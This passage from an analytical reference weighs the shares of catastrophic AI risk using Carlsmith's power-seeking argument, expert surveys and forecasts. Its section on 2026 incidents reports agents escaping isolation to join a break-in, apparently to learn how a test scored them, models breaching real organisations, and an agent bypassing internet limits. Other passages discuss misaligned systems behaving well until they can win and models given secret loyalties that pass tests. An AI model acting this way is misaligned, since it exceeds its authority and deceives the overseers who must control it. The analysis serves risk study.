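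| Some systems in use do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The percentages can be multiplied even if the conditions aren't independent, because each percentage assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. The chance of two things both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The estimates are hard to make, though. To judge the fifth condition properly, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every earlier chance to prevent it.

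The number of steps can also affect the answer. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80%, and so gives every step 80%, will get 26% for a six-step argument and 11% for the same argument split into ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has called this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith regrouped his argument into three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also noted that his product was a lower bound, because AI systems could take power even if one of the conditions failed. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

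In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate conditions. The original 5% is now mainly of historical interest. Companies already sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, so the second condition looks much more likely to hold than it did in 2021, and many people would also raise the first. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged, including the one about how hard it is to make AI systems safe, gives 9.9%.

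The superforecasters were more worried than he was about the first three conditions and much less worried about the rest. The two columns are close in the fourth row, at 14% and 10% for at least a trillion dollars of damage, but differ by a factor of ten in the fifth. So the main dispute is whether people would regain control after such damage, and comparing the forecasts only at the $1 trillion threshold would hide it almost completely.

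Carlsmith thinks serious incidents would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. He lists several ways this correction could fail. AI systems might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from the incidents. Safe methods might cost more than unsafe ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. Misaligned systems might behave well until they could win. The superforecasters' 5% implies that correction would work 95% of the time, even in a world where it had already failed badly.

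Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the exercise made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move him far. He found the written arguments unpersuasive, and he was unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on questions about distant decades, where their record is less proven. He also considered the last condition largely a matter of ethics. Replacing their 40% for that condition with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% product. Medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median for the whole, but the multiple stage fallacy would also produce such a gap.

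A more recent challenge is that the chain is too narrow. Stix and colleagues argue that an AI system with no unintended goals could still malfunction while it controls something vital. They expect companies and governments to give AI systems so much access that either misalignment or a malfunction could cause a disaster, and they think it "highly unlikely" that society would never encounter such a threat. They give no date, however, so even if the threat is almost certain to arise eventually, it may be unlikely in the next ten years. Carlsmith's figure excludes such malfunctions, so it understates the risk if loss of control is defined to include them.

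### Why loss of control dominates at the highest threshold

Most hazards no longer count as catastrophic if the threshold is set close to extinction. Epidemics slow down, engineers repair damaged networks, and wars usually end with many survivors on both sides. A capable AI system that opposed humanity, however, would keep working against recovery and could use several weapons in turn. Carlsmith also points out that such a system could copy itself and would not catch diseases.

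The estimates above show how much this can change the total. If the catastrophe in Carlsmith's original estimate killed all 8 billion people, a 5% chance by 2070 would mean 400 million expected deaths, or about 8 million a year. The superforecasters' 0.2% would mean about 340,000 a year. Righetti's average for AI-assisted attacks by individuals and very small groups was 28,000 a year. Even with the superforecasters' estimate, loss of control would account for 92% of the expected deaths from these two sources.

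That calculation assumes that everyone dies, which neither Carlsmith nor the superforecasters claimed. People who had permanently lost power might live under AI systems for centuries. If only one takeover in ten killed everyone, the low estimate would fall to 34,000 deaths a year, about the same as for the biological attacks. Ranking loss of control first by expected deaths therefore requires a third number, the proportion of people who would die, and the evidence for that is no better than for the other two.

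Estimates of loss-of-control risk have less evidence behind them than those for any other domain. For biological risk, Righetti could start from the number of science graduates and a few known cases of people who might have chosen a biological weapon, and researchers have since run a laboratory trial. No such counts exist for any of Carlsmith's six conditions. The absence of past takeovers doesn't set an upper limit on the risk, because no system existed that could have attempted one, whereas decades without a biological attack provide some evidence about people who had the means to carry one out.

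The method of Murray and colleagues starts with the number of attackers and how often each one tries, but loss of control has no attackers to count. They also note that there is little data on harm caused by AI. The 50-fold gap between 0.2% and Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% is therefore a difference of judgement that existing data cannot settle.

### The incidents of 2026

The closest thing to a record of loss of control comes from 2026, when AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits that developers had set. METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test scored them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but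 the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

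Several cases at two companies within six months show that agents exceed their authority often enough for it to be a practical problem. Estimating a rate would also require the number of similar runs in which agents stayed within their limits, and the number of breaches that nobody noticed or disclosed. Most of the agents were taking tests of cyber skills in which developers had asked them to attack something, so the cases probably overstate the danger in ordinary office work.

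The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's Astra in a simulation. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these figures come from one simulated setting with the cyber safeguards switched off.

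The incidents are much weaker evidence about severity. The accounts describe intrusions but no deaths and no damage near $1.4 billion, so the incidents count as deviations on the scale of Stix and colleagues. But one company went a week without knowing what its agents had done, which is worrying as a sign of persistence, and a scale in dollars does not capture that.

Extrapolating from small incidents to large ones requires knowing how quickly the frequency falls as damage rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cause ten incidents a year with more than $1 million of damage. If the frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in damage, an incident with more than $1 trillion of damage happens once in 100,000 years. If it falls about threefold, one happens about once a century. A handful of small incidents is too little data to show which case is closer to the truth.

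It is also doubtful that a takeover would be a larger version of these incidents. Agents that break rules to learn how a test scores them are closer to cheating than to seeking power. A misaligned system that behaved well while it waited for a better opportunity would not appear in the count of incidents, however dangerous it was. But incidents do prompt corrections. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, as Carlsmith's account of correction would predict. The incidents therefore support the view that developers find it hard to build agents that stay within limits, which is relevant to his third and fourth conditions. They provide almost no evidence about the fifth, on which he and the superforecasters differ most.

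### Whether the category is too wide

Critics can object that loss of control is broad enough to make the concentration claim true by definition. Every catastrophe that counts involves AI and a human failure to prevent it, so an author could describe almost any of them as a loss of control. The hardest case to classify is a slow handover, in which people leave more and more decisions in companies, armies and governments to machines until they can no longer take them back.

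The first invented table in this reference can show how much the definition matters. Its 840,000 expected deaths consisted of 220,000 from biological attacks and cyberattacks, 500,000 from loss of control and 120,000 from thirty other hazards. Suppose that, of the 500,000, permanent takeovers cause 200,000, disasters that people eventually contain cause 50,000 and a slow handover causes 250,000. Suppose also that half of the deaths from the other hazards involve AI systems that nobody could reliably direct, such as trading systems that crash a market.

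| Definition of loss of control | Expected deaths in the domain | Share of the three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm from AI systems that people cannot reliably direct | 560,000 | 93% |
| Takeovers, contained disasters and slow handover | 500,000 | 86% |
| Takeovers and contained disasters | 250,000 | 56% |
| Permanent takeovers only | 200,000 | 50% |

The risk is the same in every row. The three domains hold a comfortable majority of it under the first two definitions, a narrow majority under the third and no majority under the fourth. This result depends on the size of the slow handover, which is an invented figure. With these totals, the three domains keep their majority as long as the excluded part of loss of control stays below 300,000 deaths.

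A very high threshold makes the problem worse. If an author counts only catastrophes in which humans permanently lose power to AI systems, and classifies all of them as loss of control, the claim is impossible to refute. The narrowest definition of loss of control makes it refutable again. In the example, only takeovers and the slow handover pass that threshold, and takeovers account for 44% of the deaths.

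Defenders of the claim can reply that narrower definitions are available, such as Carlsmith's. It covers only systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives, and leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people or in which misalignment does harm without power-seeking. A war that commanders start on faulty AI advice would fall outside this definition and count against the claim. This answers the charge that the claim is true by definition, though the boundary remains blurred in places. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when control was lost, and a sudden takeover might succeed only because people had already handed over so much. They left the gradual loss of human power out of their own study as too uncertain.

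An author who defines loss of control narrowly must use probabilities that forecasters gave for that definition. The superforecasters who put Carlsmith's scenario at 1% by 2070 also estimated a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by that year. If it arrived by then, they estimated a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI "out of control" by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. The later date explains some of the difference from 1%, and the looser wording may explain some too, but nobody asked the forecasters a question that would separate the two effects.

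## What expert surveys and forecasts say about the shares

Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk cover a single domain, and they use different thresholds, time periods and definitions. To work out each domain's share, researchers need to ask one panel the same question about many kinds of AI risk. They have seldom done this, and most earlier surveys asked only how dangerous AI is as a whole.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to estimate the shares, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon. At the threshold it used, the results don't support the claim that biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks make up most of the catastrophic risk from AI, though the survey's design makes such concentration hard to detect.

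### How the survey worked

A team of five at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran the survey from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

The 24 risks come from a database at MIT that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number qualified to rate each risk ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

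For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", nobody adds new protections against AI risks. In the second, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them.

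| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Average chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
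| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order of the top few risks is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and from 12% to 25% for power centralisation. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%.

With mitigations, every risk became less severe on average, but none fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

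The largest falls were mostly among the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find these risks easier to reduce, that work on them may already have begun, or that high numbers have further to fall. The last explanation doesn't fit competitive dynamics very well, which started about five points below dangerous capabilities but fell by the same ten points. This suggests that some experts think governments or companies could do something about a race.

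### The most that the three domains could hold

The 24 risks don't match the three domains exactly. The closest are weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and AI misalignment, and their averages add up to 59.5 percentage points. Their share of the total also depends on the averages for the other 21 risks. The table below uses exact averages where Saeri and colleagues state them, and otherwise the lowest value that fits their summary. For example, environmental harm and inequality were at 12% and 11% after mitigation, so they must have been at least that high before it.

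| Risks | Average chance of catastrophe | Sum in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, AI misalignment | 21.5%, 21.0%, about 17% | 59.5 |
| Power centralisation, competitive dynamics, governance failure, false information | 18.0%, 16.6%, about 14%, 12.8% | 61.4 |
| Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment | At least 12%, at least 11% | At least 23 |
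| Nine other risks | At least 10% each | At least 90 |
| The last six risks | At least 5% each | At least 30 |
| All 24 | | At least 263.9 |

The three closest risks therefore make up at most about 23% of the total, and less if any of the minimum values is too low. If all 24 risks were equal, any three would make up 12.5%. So the panel may consider these three up to nearly twice as dangerous as the average risk on the list, but it attributes most of the total to the other 21 risks.

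The total of 264 points is the average number of the 24 risks that turn catastrophic by 2030, about 2.6 or more. One event can count several times. An AI-assisted pandemic could belong under weapons, dangerous capabilities and, if a race had led a company to release the model too early, competitive dynamics. The total is not the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask for. They warn that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If the 24 risks were independent, these averages would give at least a 94% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk.

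### How far the ceiling moves

Several choices behind the 23% are open to dispute. Dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap heavily, and Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. If every catastrophe counted under dangerous capabilities also counted in another category, dangerous capabilities would add nothing and should be left out.

Other adjustments favour the claim that the three risks make up most of the total. By the survey's definition, competitive dynamics are dangerous because a race makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. That makes them a risk factor, like governance failure. Both cause harm through other risks on the list, so counting them separately inflates the share left for risks outside the three. If loss of control includes a slow handover of power, it would also include the category of lost human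 agency, and perhaps the one for interactions among many AI systems.

The most important dispute is about small probabilities. It is hard to believe that all 24 risks, including toxic content, have at least a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe within five years even after mitigation. People who divide points among five boxes may be reluctant to leave one empty, and someone with no opinion who spreads the points evenly would put 20 of them on catastrophe. The panel as a whole was not answering at random, since average severity for the top risks was about 3.5 out of 5 and an even spread would give 3.0. But even a slight tendency to put points in every box would hide a real concentration of catastrophic risk.

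For example, suppose that three risks each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 21 each have a 0.5% chance. The three then make up 59% of the total. If experts add five percentage points to every estimate, the three rise to 10% each and the others to 5.5% each, so the three make up 21% of the total. That is close to the ceiling calculated from the real survey.

The next table tests how much each of these points matters.

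| Change to the calculation | Ceiling on the share of the risks closest to the three domains |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Remove dangerous capabilities as a double count | 16% |
| Remove competitive dynamics and governance failure as risk factors | 26% |
| Count lost human agency and multi-agent risks as loss of control, at an assumed 17% each | 34% |
| Take five points off every risk | 31% |
| Take ten points off every risk, down to a minimum of zero | 55% |

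Only the last change gives a majority on its own, and it assumes that about half the value of the panel's highest figures, and most or all of the value of many others, is an artefact of the format. Removing the two risk factors, adding the broader kinds of loss of control and taking off five points together give about 50%. That figure is still an upper bound, and reaching it requires making every choice in favour of the concentration claim.

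The two largest categories are also broader than the domains they represent. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, and "dangerous capabilities" includes persuasion and political strategy. Some of the points in both categories belong in the remainder, and moving them there would lower every figure in the table.

Another question in the survey avoids the problem with small probabilities by asking all the experts to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. The risk chosen most often was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%.

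If everyone used all three choices, weapons and dangerous capabilities received 16% of them. AI misalignment was not among the five most popular choices, so it can have added at most another seven percentage points, for a total between 16% and 23%. This is close to the share calculated from the probabilities, although respondents here did not have to fill in boxes and were not confined to their own fields. If most of the panel had believed the concentration claim, they would have chosen little else. However, the question was about which risks would cause harm, and an expert who expects more harm from disinformation by 2030 could still think that a pandemic is the more likely catastrophe.

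### What the experts counted as catastrophic

The survey's definition of a catastrophe makes it easier for risks other than biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks to count as catastrophic. Its scale covers ten types of harm, including deaths, financial losses, and damage to privacy, civil rights, democratic norms and the environment. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, experts who saw several possible types of harm had to use the most severe one. A "total surveillance state" therefore ranks with the death of a million people, and a risk that could cause many types of harm has more ways to reach the top level.

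Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the survey gives too little weight to power centralisation, and a fairer scale would reduce the share of the three domains further. But the same category also includes losses of $100 billion, and a fairer scale might exclude many of those.

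The question also did not require the harm to come from a single event. One expert expected that losses from biased AI decisions in areas such as hiring, insurance and loans would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. That is $100 billion over five years, which on one reading is a catastrophe, though it would not count under a law that covers only single incidents. The team had set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion until the experts who tested the survey pointed out that existing harms already exceeded that every year. The team raised it to $100 billion, but the level below, "severe", ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

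At the other end of the scale, the top level covers every outcome from a million deaths to human extinction, so experts couldn't distinguish a risk that might kill a million people from one that might kill everyone. The shares above are based on the expected number of catastrophes and can't be converted into shares of expected deaths, the measure on which loss of control and biological attacks gain most. Someone could accept every number in the survey and still believe that these two domains dominate at very high death tolls.

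It is also unclear how much of the harm AI adds. Vasco Grilo, commenting on *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, asked whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered all sources of risk. If they wouldn't, experts may be attributing harms to AI just because people are building it into nearly everything, when those harms would have happened anyway.

One panellist raised a similar difficulty with a medical example. Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula that works worse for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance doesn't cover, it isn't clear how many of the deaths the formula causes. It is similarly unclear how much AI adds to inequality, environmental damage and false information, which all existed long before it. This is much less of a problem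 for misalignment, which can't happen without AI. Asking only about the harm AI adds would therefore probably raise the three domains' share, though nobody has tested by how much.

### Who answered, and how their answers combine

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists on AI risk because few other people can compare 24 technical categories. They acknowledge that specialists have no measured record of accurate forecasts, and that research on long-range forecasting finds they often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They also note that some panellists nominated themselves through a public form and may be more worried than other experts. Of the 826 people whom the team invited directly or on a colleague's suggestion, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

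MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew panellists from universities, governments, banks and AI safety institutes. Nine people reported working for frontier AI companies, and 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, including Chin and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, whose own papers on catastrophic risk list six and four risks. The survey is therefore not fully independent of the literature it might be used to check.

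The shares may be distorted because different people rated different risks. Environmental specialists rated environmental harm and weapons specialists rated weapons, and each group may exaggerate its own subject by a different amount. Saeri and colleagues note that panellists may be especially concerned about the areas they work on. Exaggeration would not affect the shares if it multiplied every figure by the same factor. Because different people rated different risks, the 23% is also not the view of any individual, and some experts who consider three risks dominant may have rated only those three.

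The averages are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If eight of ten experts put a risk at 2% and the other two put it at 60%, the mean is 13.6% and the median is 2%. Disagreement of this kind was common, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophe. One person who rated discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm, leaving none for catastrophe, yet the panel's average probability of catastrophe for that risk was at least 5%. Medians would probably be lower for most risks. Using them would reduce the shares of risks that a minority of experts rate much higher than the rest do, and these risks could be inside or outside the three domains.

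Saeri and colleagues say that their results are broadly consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose test, because an estimate of 20% would pass even if the platforms' estimate were 2%. The rankings may still be useful if the levels are wrong, but calculating each risk's share also requires accurate ratios between the risks.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

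The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2031, and an even chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 16% by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

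These figures are very hard to reconcile with the Delphi survey, whose panel gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, with a far higher number of deaths. If that panel took catastrophe to mean a single deadly or costly event, its estimate implies a chance well above 16% for a much smaller event from any AI cause. The gap comes partly from comparing means with medians and partly from the Delphi survey's inclusion of intangible and accumulated harms. The rest is probably due to differences in who answered. Anyone who trusts the forecasting panel more should treat the Delphi probabilities as too high by a large factor, and there is no reason to expect that factor to be the same for all 24 risks.

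Among the likely causes forecasters named, autonomous or AI-assisted military systems ranked just below cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI by people ranked lower still.

Cyberattacks and deliberate weaponisation belong to the three domains, but transport accidents do not. Military systems could fall inside or outside them, because a drone that attacks the wrong target might be an ordinary accident or a loss of control. The classification of infrastructure errors matters most, since forecasters named them about as often as cyberattacks. A definition of loss of control that covers any harm from AI systems that people can't reliably direct would include many of these errors, and might then place most of the commonly named causes inside the three domains. Carlsmith's definition, which requires systems that seek power,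 would exclude nearly all of them.

How often forecasters mention a cause is weak evidence of its share of the risk. The threshold of 50 deaths is also low, so a derailment caused by a rail signalling failure could count the same as an engineered pandemic. Deliberate weaponisation's low ranking is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that biological attacks matter more as the threshold rises.

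In its other question, the institute asked experts for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their median answers depend heavily on how quickly AI improves.

| Period | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach that size, since some expected earlier disasters to lead to protections first.

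If risk means expected deaths, the shares depend almost entirely on what could cause the largest catastrophes. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, so even a 0.08% chance of losing at least that many by 2030 means at least 640,000 expected deaths. A 16% chance of an event that kills 50 people means eight expected deaths. The forecasts for mass deaths don't separate the causes within AI, so they don't show how much of that risk comes from loss of control, biological weapons or a war.

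The institute did compare AI with other dangers, dividing each person's figure for AI catastrophe by the same person's figure for catastrophe from any cause this century. The median expert's ratio was 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Experts with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those with low ratios considered the other dangers substantial too. The same dispute over boundaries arises within AI risk, and it can move a share from less than a third to two-thirds or more. The median ratios in the two scenarios differ by a similar amount, so forecasters would also need to agree on the speed of AI progress before their shares could agree.

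One question was about democracies becoming authoritarian, a harm outside the three categories. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies today. With rapid AI progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of them would become authoritarian by 2040, although the median forecast without any assumption about progress was for little change. In the same rapid-progress scenario, the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 5%. On the Delphi survey's scale, an authoritarian takeover is "severe", and it counts as catastrophic only if democracy collapses worldwide or authoritarian rule becomes permanent. With a lower threshold for lasting damage to institutions, the takeovers in the forecast could count as catastrophic, and their 25% chance is higher than any the panel gave for mass deaths from AI by 2050.

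### Earlier surveys and the sources of disagreement

Before 2025, researchers usually compared AI with other dangers or asked only about the worst outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate the risk of catastrophe and extinction. The AI specialists' median forecast, cited by Saeri and colleagues, was a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, while the superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. For catastrophes by 2030, which the tournament defined as at least 800 million deaths, Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% from tournaments of this kind. The top Delphi figure is about 60 to 2,000 times as high, and the difference in threshold must account for much of that. These forecasts treat AI as a single cause, so they don't show how much of the risk is biological, cyber or loss of control.

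A 2021 survey of researchers by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did divide up the risk from AI, and respondents spread their probability over several scenarios. The survey predates ChatGPT and the agents of 2026, but it suggests that disagreement about where the danger lies did not begin with long lists of everyday harms.

| Elicitation | Who answered | Threshold | Horizon | Result | What it shows about shares within AI risk |
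|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 specialists on AI risk | More than a million deaths, $100 billion or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | At most about 23% for the three closest risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, smaller events | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 62%, 70% and 35% | Only which causes people named most often |
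| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, mass deaths | AI experts | More than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress | Nothing |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and AI specialists | Human extinction | 2100 | About 0.4% for superforecasters, about 3% for specialists | Nothing |

The rows differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference affects the shares, but the threshold probably matters most. Many things could cause a loss of $100 billion, while very few could kill 800 million people, so a higher threshold concentrates the risk in fewer causes. A longer horizon leaves more time for dangers that require better AI than exists today, such as a takeover. The Delphi survey combined a fairly low threshold with a horizon of only five years, and both choices lower the share for loss of control.

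The length of the list affects the shares. With 24 categories, 21 of them outside the three domains, even modest probabilities add up to a large remainder. If the team had merged the risks about discrimination, information, jobs and power into four broad categories, experts would probably have given each one less than the sum of its parts, and the share of the three domains would have risen. Short lists are also biased, because respondents tend to give too little probability to whatever falls under "other".

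Whether specialists give higher estimates than superforecasters, as is usually found, also depends on the threshold. Saeri and colleagues describe this pattern for extreme outcomes, but superforecasters gave the higher estimate for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters may be sceptical of unprecedented catastrophes without being optimistic about AI overall. If so, using their estimates instead of specialists' would lower the figures most for the largest disasters, including those from loss of control, and might make the risk look less concentrated. On Carlsmith's chain of conditions, too, superforecasters' estimates were close to his for a trillion dollars of damage but ten times lower for what would follow.

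The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face and before OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. Specialists answering today might give more points to cyberattacks and misalignment, but they might also be more worried about the race between companies, so it is unclear which way the shares would move.

The institute's method of taking each person's own ratio could give a direct estimate of the three domains' share of the risk. Every respondent would have to rate all the risks at several thresholds, such as $100 billion, a million deaths and a tenth of humanity, with a rule for events that fit more than one risk. This would be more work for each expert. The Delphi team had already limited the detail of its categories to avoid overburdening people, and its study of 24 risks still took three rounds and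 three months.

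## Hazards outside the three domains

The Delphi panel gave most of its points to risks other than weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, but the scores don't show how those risks could become catastrophes. Five of them have arguments detailed enough to examine: a seizure of power with the help of AI, war between major powers, a slow loss of human influence, mass manipulation, and failures of AI in systems that people depend on. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a longer list of challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, including how to treat AI systems that might be conscious and who should control resources in space. Those questions could matter for centuries, but nobody can yet estimate their effects in deaths or dollars.

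### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep services running, and enough of the public to put up with the result. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could replace all this help. A small group with a large AI workforce might then seize existing institutions, grow rich enough to ignore them, or confuse the public so badly that nobody organises against it.

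AI could enable a coup in several ways. A country might train its military AI systems to obey the head of state rather than the law. A developer might give its models a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests and pass the loyalty on to later models. A state with a large lead in hacking might take over another country's military systems. A small force could be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading the rest of the army to stay out.

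The researcher Tom Davidson discusses plots to overthrow governments with AI in the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). In a report from the same year, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk.

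Getting rich enough to ignore everyone else would take longer. A country that starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%, would have half of world output after about five years and 99% after about 25. It would need to keep its lead in AI throughout, despite rivals and spies.

The worst outcome is a tyranny that nobody can remove. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a small group with unchecked power can do. Past dictators eventually died or lost the support they relied on. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death, and strikes would achieve little against a government that didn't need human workers.

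An interviewer summed up Davidson's view as a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps a 2% chance of a coup without AI. This rough estimate seems to refer to the United States. On these figures, AI adds about 0.27 percentage points a year to the chance of a coup. In Righetti's model of biological attacks by individuals and very small groups, AI adds about 24,000 expected deaths a year. A coup would have to kill nine million people on average to add as many expected deaths, and few coups have come close to that.

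The main reason to count a seizure of power as a catastrophe is therefore lasting damage to institutions. By that measure, a permanent dictatorship in a major power would be among the worst events in history even if it killed nobody.

An AI-enabled power grab may well not happen. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never occur in mature democracies, that powerful people would resist losing their position, and that several companies might stay close enough to each other that none gains a decisive lead. Plotters might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them. 80,000 Hours still considers the problem among the most pressing in the world, but that judgement also takes into account how few people work on it, so it isn't an estimate of the problem's share of the risk.

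### War between major powers

AI could make a large war more likely without anyone intending it. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI has a reason to attack before that happens. Competition to control the most powerful systems also raises the stakes, which 80,000 Hours thinks could make powerful actors more willing to take risks.

AI could create dangers in decisions about nuclear weapons. If a warning system reports incoming missiles, a leader may have only minutes to decide whether the report is true. An AI system that combines data from many sensors might catch a false alarm that people would miss, but it might also produce one that they find too convincing to question. AI could also help a state find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines, which would give the enemy a reason to fire its missiles early, before they could be destroyed. The Federation of American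 Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns more generally that AI may shorten the time for a response and make failures harder to deal with.

A nuclear war between major powers could kill hundreds of millions of people. No well-known estimate covers how much AI adds to the chance of such a war, but the historical record allows a rough comparison with other AI risks. Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with more than 50 million deaths occurred about once every 346 years, which comes to at least 145,000 expected deaths a year. If AI made such wars a sixth more frequent, it would add about 24,000 expected deaths a year, as many as in Righetti's model of biological attacks.

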